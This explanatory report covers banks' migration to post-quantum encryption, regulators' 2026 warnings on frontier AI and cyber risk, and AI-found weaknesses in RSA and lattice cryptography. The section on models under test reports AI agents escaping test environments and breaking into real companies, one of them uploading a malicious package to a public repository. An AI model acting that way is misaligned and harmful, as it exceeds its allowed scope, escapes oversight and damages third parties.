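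The replacement of SHA-1, a widely used hash function, was a much simpler change and shows how long this can take. Its successor has been available since 2002, and researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1 at around the same time. In 2017 a team demonstrated a practical attack. NIST retired SHA-1 in 2022 but set the deadline for phasing it out at the end of 2030, 28 years after the successor appeared.

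Most of the official plans also recommend crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly without redesigning the system that uses it, so that banks don't have to repeat all this the next time a method fails. In practice, a payment program sends each message to a central service for signing instead of containing its own copy of RSA, and a setting in that service determines the method. Changing the setting changes the signature for every program that uses the service. Agility requires more equipment, more training and testing of more combinations, and it does not help if the partner at the other end can't change too.

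### Central banks try the new methods on payment messages

The BIS and several European central banks have tested parts of this process in Project Leap. The first phase, in 2023, dealt with keeping messages secret. BIS's *Project Leap proves the viability of a quantum-safe financial system* describes how the Bank of France and Germany's Bundesbank sent test payment messages through an encrypted tunnel between servers in Paris and Frankfurt. The tunnel combined a traditional public-key method with quantum-resistant ones. It worked, but it was a new connection between two willing partners, and it did not change the payment messages sent through it.

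The second phase was harder because it changed the messages themselves, in a test version of an existing system. BIS's *Project Leap* (2025) reports on these tests with T2, which settles large euro payments between banks in real time. The Bank of Italy joined the French and German central banks, along with Swift and Nexi-Colt, whose networks carry messages to T2.

The team used liquidity transfers, instructions that move money between accounts in the system. Normally the sender signs the message's header with RSA. The message travels over one of the two networks to T2's gateway, where a program checks the signature before the instruction goes on towards settlement. The team replaced the header's RSA signature with one made by Dilithium, which NIST later standardised, with changes, as ML-DSA. The message's outer envelope kept its RSA signature. Because the existing checking program could handle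 only one kind of signature, the team built a second program and routed the new signatures to it.

The central banks then ran four kinds of test:

- They sent messages with valid new signatures, first individually and then in a batch of 50. The gateway accepted them.
- They signed a message with the wrong secret key. The gateway rejected it and returned the correct error message.
- Each participant used different software for the new method, some of it commercial and some open source. The programs understood one another, and the BIS calls this part surprisingly straightforward.
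- They timed the signature checks. A check took 209.9 milliseconds on average with the new method, compared with 28.1 with RSA.

The BIS's averages show that checking took about 7.5 times as long, although it describes the slowdown as at least tenfold. In a busy system, a single machine checking 400,000 messages a day one after another would need about 3 hours with RSA and more than 23 with Dilithium, so the operator would have to buy more computing power. Most of the 209.9 milliseconds probably came from the experimental software around the calculation, rather than from the heavier mathematics, which is the BIS's explanation. Well-tuned programs can check a Dilithium signature in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a finished product might be much faster.

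The experiment also left out several steps that make a bank's migration slow. The team kept the secret keys in ordinary files instead of hardware security modules, and used bare keys instead of certificates, so it did not test expiry dates or the chain of companies that vouch for a key. No transfer settled, because T2 had no certificate on file for the new keys. Replies from T2 still carried RSA signatures. The team had hoped to test hybrid signatures but found that T2 would need substantial changes first, because its designers had not planned for two methods at once. Even with its small change, the team encountered a mismatch between a supplier's software and the gateway's version of Java.

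Project Leap is therefore good evidence that a large payment system can recognise the new signatures, but much weaker evidence of how long a full migration would take. T2, a system at the centre of euro payments, also lacks crypto-agility because it cannot accept two signature methods. The BIS concludes that payment systems will have to become more agile before or during the migration, and that the schedule will depend heavily on suppliers.

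### The timetables, and whom they bind

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on defending computer systems, published its timetable for changing encryption in March 2025. By 2028 an organisation should have found the systems that need upgrading and made a plan, by 2031 it should have completed the highest-priority changes, and by 2035 it should have finished. According to *NCSC*, a summary of the timetable by the Italian research institute FBK, organisations should also have told their suppliers what they need by 2028. On 3 December 2026 a spokesperson for the prime minister pointed to the NCSC's timetable, and the Jerusalem Post still gave 2031 and 2035 as the target dates. The NSA's warning therefore does not seem to have changed them by then.

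Under the European Union's June 2025 roadmap, member states should start the transition and have national plans by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by 2030, and move as many other systems as feasible by 2035. In the United States, NIST's draft timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve methods also sets deadlines in 2030 and 2035. The NSA has a stricter schedule for national security systems, under which new purchases must meet its post-quantum requirements from January 2027.

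The G7 Cyber Expert Group's roadmap, from January 2026, is the main attempt to coordinate these dates for the financial sector. It describes six phases: preparation, inventory, planning, migration, testing and continued monitoring. The group suggests 2035 as an overall target and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems. It chose 2035 because several governments already use that date, it roughly fits expert forecasts of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, and migrations take a long time. The earlier target for critical systems is meant to limit the damage if such a computer arrives sooner than forecast. Firms mostly decide which of their own systems are critical.

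| Timetable | Plan ready | Most important systems | Remaining systems | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, NCSC | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | Large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure |
| European Union | End of 2026, for national plans | 2030 | 2035, where feasible | Member states |
| United States, NIST proposal | No date | Old methods discouraged after 2030 | Old methods forbidden after 2035 | Federal agencies, though industry often follows |
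| United States, NSA | No date | New purchases from January 2027 | Later dates vary by type of equipment | National security systems |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | No date | 2030 to 2032 | 2035 | Financial firms and authorities |

None of these timetables by itself obliges an ordinary commercial bank to replace its encryption by a given date. The British timetable is guidance, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports that it is aimed mainly at technical decision-makers and the people responsible for risk in large organisations. The EU roadmap is a request to governments. A US law of December 2022 requires only federal agencies to make inventories of vulnerable systems. The G7 group says explicitly that its statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

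Banks in the EU do have some related binding duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer risk in finance. DORA requires them to keep track of how new technologies might affect their security. Auer and colleagues add that it has required an inventory of certificates since January 2025, which gives a bank part of the list it needs to change its encryption. But neither duty sets a date for replacing RSA.

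Advice can still have an effect through the market. A company that sells security modules to both the US government and banks has to meet the NSA's requirements for the government, and will probably sell the same product to banks. Banks may therefore get the equipment before their own regulators would have forced companies to make it.

The dates are close enough to allow joint planning, but even small differences matter on shared connections. If a bank in Paris finishes its critical systems in 2030 and its partner in London finishes in 2031, the link between them must accept the old encryption method for another year, unless one of them makes a special effort. Auer and colleagues therefore want central banks and supervisors to agree on common dates and technical choices and to monitor progress. The G7 group has promised to share information on progress between countries.

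### FINMA's survey and guidance

The Swiss regulator provided a count of how many institutions had begun, which the other plans lacked. FINMA (2026) surveyed 60 Swiss financial institutions between November 2025 and January 2026, and published the results with recommendations on 9 July 2026 as Guidance 05/2026. The 60 included insurers, fund managers and market operators as well as banks, so the results describe the financial sector as a whole.

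FINMA's press release says that institutions were aware of the risk but that most had no clear roadmap, and it gives no percentages. Ivezic and the law firm CMS, in CMS's *FINMA guidance warns Swiss financial institutions should prepare for post-quantum cyber risks*, report the same main figures from the guidance itself:

| Preparation for quantum-safe encryption | Share of the 60 institutions |
|---|---|
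| No measures planned or carried out | 72% |
| Strategic decision by senior management or the board | 28% |
| Strategic decision and a project under way | 20% |
| Specific roadmap | 8% |

In a group of 60, 8% is five institutions. About half of the group planned to draw up a roadmap within one to three years, according to Ivezic's fuller account, and 43% had not decided whether to have one.

About two-thirds of the institutions expected that within ten years a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in under 24 hours, so disbelief does not explain the inaction. In a 2024 survey of specialists that Auer and colleagues cite, only 27% expected a machine that could break today's public-key methods within ten years. Among the Swiss institutions, 69% thought quantum risks would become relevant to their own business within seven years.

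Their plans do not fit well with those expectations. The few institutions with a roadmap mostly assumed they would need four or five years to protect their critical data and processes. An institution that drew up its roadmap in 2028 and took five years would finish this work in 2033, only three years before the end of the ten-year period. If an attacker copied a client's file in 2032 that had to stay secret for ten years, it would be exposed from 2036 to 2042. Less critical systems would take longer to protect. Ivezic cites a study that estimates a full migration would take 8 to 12 years for a medium-sized enterprise and 12 to 15 or more for a large one.

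The low numbers are partly excusable, because NIST had published its standards only about 15 months before the survey began, and a bank can't install products that its suppliers haven't made. Institutions also had more immediate worries. In a preliminary survey by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, members regarded the risks of generative AI as far more urgent than quantum computing. The federation also reported that regulators' and the industry's expectations were far apart. Its survey covers a different part of finance and comes from an organisation that represents the firms concerned, so it supports the Swiss results only loosely. Neither excuse applies to the inventory, which a bank can start without any new products. In the Swiss survey, 76% of respondents saw high or very high value in having one.

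In its guidance, FINMA asks institutions to take most of the steps that the mid-sized bank took above. The board should adopt a strategy, with a roadmap by mid-2027 at the latest and target dates for migrating critical processes and for completing the migration. The institution should examine every business process, including those it outsources, and keep an up-to-date inventory. It should protect long-lived data first, using hybrids if appropriate. It should require crypto-agility in new systems and in new contracts for outsourced software and data services, and add the requirement to existing contracts as soon as it can.

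The roadmap date falls about six months after the EU's date for national plans and at least six months before the British date for an organisation's plan. But FINMA set no date for finishing the change. Each institution chooses its own, so it can allow for its systems and suppliers but can also pick a distant year. Ivezic predicts that FINMA will issue firmer rules with deadlines if too many institutions choose the late 2030s.

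### Whether the existing rules were enough

FINMA did not ask for a new law. It argues that Swiss rules on governance and risk management already cover quantum computers, because they require institutions to control their risks without naming particular technologies. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Quantum Computing* takes the same view and says that no new regulation is needed for now, but it tells banks to draw up a roadmap. The Swiss Financial Innovation Desk's *Action Plan to a Quantum Safe Financial Future*, a government document, says that institutions have no specific legal duty to be quantum-safe, but that regulators expect them to manage the risk proactively.

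This reading of the law seems reasonable, since a bank that must control operational risk can hardly exclude a risk it expects to face within seven years. Technology-neutral rules are also practical, because a supervisor can apply them to a new danger without waiting for parliament, and they do not go out of date when NIST changes a standard.

Those rules were already in force at the time of the survey, yet 72% of the institutions had neither planned nor done anything, and 43% had not decided whether they needed a roadmap. The rules covered the risk in principle but gave no specific instructions on when to act, so a board could tell itself that watching developments was a form of risk management. FINMA evidently did not think this was enough, since it concluded that numerous institutions needed to take action to keep meeting the existing requirements.

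The guidance is meant to supply the missing date without changing the law. It is not formally binding, but FINMA has said that it will give quantum risk more attention in its regular supervision, so an institution without a roadmap in late 2027 can expect questions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had given similar advice on inventories and priorities in 2024. Whether FINMA's guidance works will depend on how hard FINMA presses institutions to follow it. The survey is evidence against relying on general rules alone, but it closed more than five months before the guidance appeared, so it can't show whether adding a date and closer supervision would work better.

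FINMA returned to the subject in its annual risk review, presented on 2 December and reported by the Swiss technology magazine Netzwoche in *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026). FINMA's director, Stefan Walter, said that frontier AI and quantum computing were creating new vulnerabilities and putting existing defences under heavy pressure. He also described the sector's dependence on a few outside providers as critical. This matters for encryption because those providers control much of the migration schedule.

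The next day, FINMA called on institutions to plan ahead and cited a survey, which Reuters did not name or date. It was most likely the survey from the previous winter, because Reuters' description closely matches the July press release and FINMA does not appear to have published a newer survey. If so, the figures behind the December warning were 10 to 13 months old, and some of the institutions without a plan may have started one since July.

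## Frontier AI makes cyber attack the regulators' most immediate concern, 2026

Banks can spread a change of encryption over years, but a newly found software flaw may leave them only days to respond, and frontier AI made that danger worse in 2026. In a bulletin published in April and updated in July, Canada's banking supervisor said Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "can identify, chain, and generate vulnerability exploits at machine speed", according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw, and chaining means combining several small flaws into one route into a system. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reported that the Bank of England said much the same about frontier models in general in July.

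### How AI changes an attack

Large programs contain many mistakes that nobody has noticed, because finding them takes experts weeks of reading code. A capable model can read the same code much faster, and an attacker can run many copies of the model at once. Since banks buy much of their software from the same few suppliers, an attacker who finds a flaw in one program may be able to use it against hundreds of institutions.

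AI also helps attackers exploit flaws that a supplier has already fixed. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who studies it can learn roughly where the flaw was and attack customers who haven't installed the patch yet. Skilled people used to need some time to turn that knowledge into a working attack, which gave banks a period of relative safety that AI now shortens.

The third change is in the cost of an attack. Suppose an attempt on a bank costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs the attacker $200,000 on average, so attacking a small private bank that would yield $50,000 is unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, the same bank becomes a profitable target even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, because each success costs $20,000 on average. Institutions that were too small to be worth attacking could therefore become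 targets even if their own defences stay the same.

### Patching speed and the risk of outages

Banks had little time to install patches even before the newest AI models arrived. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, studied flaws that attackers are known to have used and found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. The card industry's security standard gives firms that handle card data a month to install critical patches. A bank that took the full month would be exposed for 25 days to an attacker who needed five. Attackers use only a small share of all flaws, so most late patches do no harm, but a bank often can't tell in advance which ones will matter. Mandiant's figures predate models like Mythos, so those models did not cause the faster attacks.

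The number of patches is a problem as well as the speed. FINMA said in December 2026 that frontier models were finding flaws in financial institutions' systems much faster, and that institutions already needed far more patches than before, according to Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026). FINMA does not seem to have given a number. For illustration, suppose a bank's staff can test and install 40 patches a week, and suppliers begin to issue 60. After ten weeks, 200 patches are waiting, and a new one joining the queue has to wait five weeks.

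The bank could clear the queue by testing less, but a faulty patch can stop a payment system. Suppose one untested patch in 500 causes an outage, and testing catches nine out of ten faulty ones. The bank can then expect about one outage every two and a half years if it installs 40 tested patches a week, compared with about six a year if it installs 60 untested ones. In practice, banks do better than this by installing the most urgent patches first and shielding systems they can't patch yet, though both take skilled staff.

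Untested updates have caused outages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, meant to help detect attacks, that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks. No attacker was involved. The damage was widespread because the update went out to customers around the world very quickly.

### How an attack on one firm spreads

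Most cyberattacks on a bank hurt only that bank and its customers. Regulators such as the FSB worry about attacks that stop many firms at once, most obviously through a shared supplier. Suppose 20 banks run their own computers, and each has a 1% chance of being out of service on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all 20 fail on the same day is effectively zero. If all 20 instead rent their computers from one cloud provider with the same 1% chance of failure, they all fail together about one day in a hundred, even though each bank is as reliable as before.

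According to the industry body UK Finance's summary of the Bank of England's July report, such dependencies include not only cloud companies but also managed service providers (which run other companies' computer systems), common software components, telecoms, energy and the frontier AI companies themselves. UK Finance also notes that a supplier can disrupt many firms by shutting down a shared service as a precaution. A cloud company may be right to switch off a service when it suspects an intruder, but its customers lose the service even if there was no intruder.

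A break-in at Avaloq, a software company that mainly serves private banks, illustrates banks' dependence on their suppliers. Avaloq noticed unusual activity in its systems in late November 2026. Intruders had got into the repository where it stores its programs' code, according to a headline that ran alongside *Finma warns against overly generous mortgage lending and new AI risks* (2026). Inside IT reported on 2 December that the extent of the attack was still unclear, so it is not yet an example of widespread damage.

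Payment systems are harder to replace than most suppliers because banks have few other ways to send each other very large sums on the same day. Suppose Bank A expects £100 million from Bank B at noon and plans to use £90 million of it to pay Bank C at one o'clock. If an attack stops B from sending the money, A has to find £90 million elsewhere or pay C late, and then C may be short too. All three banks need cash at the same time, even though none has lost money on a bad loan.

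A cyber attack on the financial system can do more damage by undermining public confidence than it does directly. Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, the government's guide to emergencies that organisations should plan for, includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Martin reports that restoring the systems could take years, and that people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so even a bank with sound loans could run out. The government does not present this scenario as a forecast.

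### Bailey's letter to the G20, August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the FSB published a short letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, who were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, covered government debt, private credit, high share prices and frontier AI. In the passage that drew most attention, Bailey wrote that "the most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk".

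Many news reports, including *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026), took this to mean that cyberattacks now ranked above every other danger to the financial system. But Bailey may have meant that cyber risk was the most immediate of the dangers from AI, since the phrase comes directly after a sentence in the FSB press release about what frontier models can do. He also wrote at some length about debt and share prices in the same letter, which fits this narrower reading better. He hedged about the danger too, writing that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

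Even on the narrower reading, the letter marks a change for the FSB. The chair's October 2025 letter opened with geopolitical tensions, trade and asset prices that looked too high (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Less than a year later, the chair asked the G20's governments to pay attention to how companies release AI models.

Bailey asked financial firms and their technology providers to do several things:

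- find and fix software flaws faster, and get better at responding to incidents and recovering from them
- prepare for severe cases in which several firms, or a supplier they share, go down together
- be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning that they start with empty machines and reinstall everything from clean copies

The last request addresses the kind of attack described in the National Risk Register. A bank that has lost its main systems can't switch to a backup if the attackers have damaged that too. It needs copies that the attackers could not reach, a record of how the systems fit together, and practice in rebuilding them. If the clean copy is from midnight and the attack comes at three in the afternoon, the bank must also work out which of the day's payments went through.

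Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes the official's warning that faster patching could itself cause operational problems if firms did not adapt their testing and recovery. The patching example above involves the same conflict, and the official did not say in his letter how a bank should resolve it.

He criticised governments more directly, writing that many countries lacked protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. He called for support for "safe and responsible model release" worldwide, and *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks "will not respect national borders". A bank supervisor can order a bank to improve its backups but usually has no power over when an AI company releases a model, so Bailey was asking finance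 ministers to help with something largely outside the control of the bodies he leads. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

The letter also connected cyber risk to the financial markets. Bailey pointed to growing investment links between AI companies and the large cloud providers (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Banks rely on some of those providers to run their systems, so a fall in AI investment could put financial pressure on suppliers that banks need in a cyber emergency. Bailey warned that one large shock, or a combination of shocks, could trigger several weaknesses at once.

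Other authorities had raised similar concerns. Claudia Buch, who heads banking supervision at the European Central Bank, wrote to the largest banks in July and gave them until the end of October to show what they were doing about the risks from new AI models, according to finews.ch's *EZB fordert von Banken Aktionsplan gegen Cyberangriffe* (2026). In May the International Monetary Fund had warned that AI was already fuelling cyberattacks on financial institutions. The IMF is a member of the FSB, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Stanciuc suggests in treating their views as independent.

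### What the FSB added in October

Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before a meeting in Bangkok. The FSB's announcement, reprinted by Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, again lists AI among the main risks, along with government bond markets and private credit. It also introduces the final version of the sound practices for adopting AI responsibly that the FSB had consulted on in June.

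These practices mainly cover financial firms' own use of AI. A bank that lets a model approve loans or answer customers needs to know what the model does and who is responsible for it. This can improve security, since attackers can exploit a badly controlled AI tool, but a bank that follows every practice could still be breached by an attacker using AI the bank doesn't control. The FSB said safe AI adoption would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027.

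The FSB also opened a consultation on modernising regulation and supervision, with high-level principles for making both more risk-focused and forward-looking. This could eventually help supervisors deal with fast-moving threats. But the October announcement does not list a separate report or tool for AI-driven attacks on banks, the problem Bailey had raised six weeks earlier. That is consistent with Moloney's remark in December that it was not clear how regulators would get to where they needed to be.

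### The Bank of England's November report

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 says that cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cites two developments since July as reasons. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, have become more sophisticated, and so have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers its model only over the internet can refuse suspicious requests or close an attacker's account, but it loses that control once people have the model on their own computers.

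The Bank also said recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control agents, both individually and when they interact. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system as a whole, was also concerned about agents inside finance. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what could happen if agents at many institutions responded to similar information. For example, if agents at ten investment funds all sell the same bond in response to the same news, its price may fall far enough to make other agents sell too. This could happen without an attacker, but an attacker who could plant false news might also start it deliberately.

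Shared suppliers raise both concerns. If many banks build their agents on one company's model, a fault in that model or a break-in at the company could affect all of them. According to the Bank's report, AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. A bank that buys AI tools to defend itself may become more dependent on a company that many other banks also rely on.

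Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports on a survey of firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the firms that responded, 88% said that frontier AI's cyber abilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The figure reflects firms' expectations rather than recorded attacks, and "moderate or high" covers a wide range.

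The Bank is preparing for attacks on several firms at once. In October an industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider. An exercise planned for December would test how the authorities coordinate when several AI-related incidents happen together, and the Bank's 2027 stress test of operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario. Such exercises can reveal, for example, that two banks plan to move to the same backup supplier, though they can't show how likely an attack is.

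### FINMA's outlook in December

In its risk review of 2 December, FINMA said it expected cyber risk to grow over the next three years. It said attacks were becoming more precise, faster and harder to detect, and institutions had less and less time to react. Netzwoche reports that small institutions were hit particularly often. Cheaper attacks could explain this, but small institutions also usually have fewer security staff, so it doesn't show that AI is the reason.

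In several cases, institutions learned of an attack only from a business partner or customer. They first needed to detect the intruder, so faster patching would not have been enough. An intruder who goes unnoticed for weeks has time to reach the backups, which makes a "bare metal" recovery much harder.

FINMA also pointed to AI agents inside the institutions. An agent is more useful if it can read client files and carry out transactions, but an attacker who takes control of it can then do both. FINMA says institutions remain responsible for the work they outsource and must know their dependencies, monitor their providers and prepare for disruptions. The legal duty is clear, but a small bank can do little to inspect a global cloud company.

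### Models under test that entered real companies' systems

The Bank of England did not name the recent incidents it mentioned, but they probably include several from the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real companies during safety or security tests. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to itself and the world.

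Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

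These incidents are good evidence that frontier models can break into at least some real organisations without a person directing each step. The malicious package matters especially to banks, because their suppliers build software partly from components in public repositories. None of the incidents was an attempted theft, and criminals using a similar model would choose their targets and keep trying.

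The incidents are much weaker evidence about how easily a model could rob a bank. No account describes a model moving money or stopping a payment system. Banks have some of the best-defended systems in the private sector, and a payment usually has to pass several checks after someone gets into the network. Disclosures of successful break-ins also don't show how many well-defended companies the models failed to enter. For a bank, the incidents are probably most useful as evidence about its suppliers, which may be no better protected than the companies that the models entered.

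### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use the same models. Bailey wrote that frontier AI "offers significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense". A software company has its own full source code, which an outside attacker often lacks, and it can search for flaws before it sells the program. It only has to fix each flaw once, and every customer can then install the correction. If models eventually found nearly all the serious flaws in a program, attackers would have few left to exploit. On this view, the large number of patches in 2026 is partly good news, because each patch fixes a flaw that already existed.

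The weakness in this argument is that banks may not install patches as soon as they are published. Suppose a model helps a supplier find and fix 100 flaws. A bank that installs 95 of the patches within a week is safer against those 95 flaws, but the other five, which perhaps nobody knew about earlier, are now easier for attackers to find. Defenders gain more where updates are quick and automatic than where a bank depends on old systems that it is afraid to change. Attackers need only one way in, and some bank equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches.

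Access to advanced models also matters, and large banks will find it easier to get the best ones and to hire people who can use them. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said Germany's banks were well prepared for the heightened risks, but he runs a large bank, so he has good reason to sound confident and can speak less surely for small ones. In July the Bank of England started a forum in which financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information about threats and defensive uses with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The FSB is also examining how financial firms can use frontier models safely for defence.

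The 2026 evidence is thin, but so far it slightly favours defenders over attackers. Martin wrote on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing noticeably more patches, and that widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws had not yet appeared. If AI had already made it easy to turn every patch into an attack, there would probably have been more exploitation. But the field changes quickly, and the open-weight models that worried the Bank of England in November were improving in the three months after he wrote.

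### Whether attacks on banks have risen

The published figures do not show that losses or outages at banks rose in 2026. The most direct count comes from FINMA, which said in December that slightly fewer reported attacks had wholly or partly succeeded than the year before, although the number remained high. A year earlier, according to GRC Report's *Swiss Authorities Warn of Intensifying Cyber, Geopolitical, & Environmental Pressures*, FINMA had found a significant increase in attacks, nearly half of which had come through outside providers.

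Serious cyber incidents in Britain were rising steeply before 2026. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that the National Cyber Security Centre had reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. These figures cover the whole economy, and the best-known victims included retailers and vehicle manufacturers. Most of the rise came before the models that alarmed regulators in 2026, so attacks can increase quickly for other reasons.

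None of these counts measures money lost or hours of service missed. Ten stolen passwords could count as ten incidents and a destroyed payment system as one, so damage could have risen or fallen while the Swiss number fell slightly. That number may also be too low, because some institutions learned of attacks only from others, and other intrusions may still be undetected. The regulators' case for urgency in 2026 therefore rested mainly on the models' demonstrated capabilities and on how many banks shared the same suppliers, and much less on losses banks had already suffered.

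## AI finds weaknesses in cryptography, November and December 2026

AI-assisted hacking gets around encryption by exploiting mistakes in software. In November and December 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics that encryption relies on. News reports often treated three sets of findings as one, though the findings concern different methods and are not equally dangerous.

| | Google DeepMind, early November | Anthropic, 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, announced 5 December |
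|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys | A new quantum attack on some lattice problems | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some methods |
| What it affects | An outdated key size | The mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Methods now in use, which nobody has officially named |
| Practical danger | Limited to systems that still use such keys | None at present | Not an "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies; no immediate threat, according to the NCSC |
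| Who checked it | Human experts guided the work | Outside cryptographers, NIST and Britain's NCSC | US agencies assessed it, and the NCSC called it valid |

### Google DeepMind and old RSA keys

Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one makes it possible to bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

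A 1024-bit key is half as long as an RSA-2048 key, but by standard estimates an ordinary computer can break it in about 2⁸⁰ operations, roughly four billion times fewer than the 2¹¹² needed for RSA-2048. NIST told US federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. The findings are therefore little evidence that the RSA keys banks mostly use today are weak. They matter to a bank that still has a short key in an old device, which is one more reason to make an inventory.

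### What improved in the attack on lattices

In papers of 30 November, Anthropic reported that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, post-quantum methods that banks are supposed to adopt.

Both methods hide a secret in equations with small errors. Hundreds of unrelated equations would make the keys large and the arithmetic slow, so the designers gave the equations a repeating structure. The coefficients come in blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns, and the first column of each block determines the rest, so 256 numbers specify all 65,536. Mathematicians call the resulting grid a module lattice. Methods that use unstructured lattices have no such pattern for an attacker to exploit, but their keys are larger. FrodoKEM, a well-known example, has a public key of 15,632 bytes, compared with 1,184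 bytes for ML-KEM-768 at a similar security level.

Anthropic's algorithm exploits the repeating structure. Its advantage is that the work grows slowly as the blocks get larger, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new body of 21 cryptographers who review such discoveries. If n is the block size and the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time is n to a power proportional to the logarithm of n. Researchers had expected the work to grow much faster, roughly exponentially with n.

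An attack can improve in this sense and still be useless. For example, suppose the older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes n^(20 × log₂ n).

| Block size, n | Older attack, steps | New attack, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |

At size 256, the new attack is far slower than the existing one. It is faster at 4,096, but neither attack is feasible at that size. ML-KEM and ML-DSA never use the larger sizes, because their stronger versions add more blocks of size 256 instead of enlarging each block. Adding blocks also slows the new attack.

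CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the real attack to break the smallest versions of the two standards. By comparison, Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed* (Shao, 2026) quotes Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell and a member of CIRG, as saying that the attack would take "science-fiction-level resources", such as a computer much larger than the observable universe.

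Anthropic had shared the results with several of these cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some of them helped design the standards in question. They know the mathematics as well as anyone but have a reputation to protect, and they used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need. However, the group also includes people who specialise in breaking such systems, and the attack is so far from practical that even a huge error in the estimate would not change that conclusion.

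Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

### Why a flaw in the remedy matters

A theoretical advance against RSA would give banks another reason to change their encryption, but an advance against ML-KEM could give them a reason to wait, because they might spend seven years installing a method and then have to replace it. Stephens-Davidowitz told Shao that the papers contained algorithmic ideas that cryptographers had not been aware of, and CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future. It is unknown whether those improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-led the team behind two of the NIST standards, thought it premature to name a single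 breakthrough that would be enough.

CIRG nevertheless recommends continuing the change. An organisation that waits keeps using RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Waiting would make sense only if a better replacement were nearly ready, and the alternatives have their own drawbacks in size or speed.

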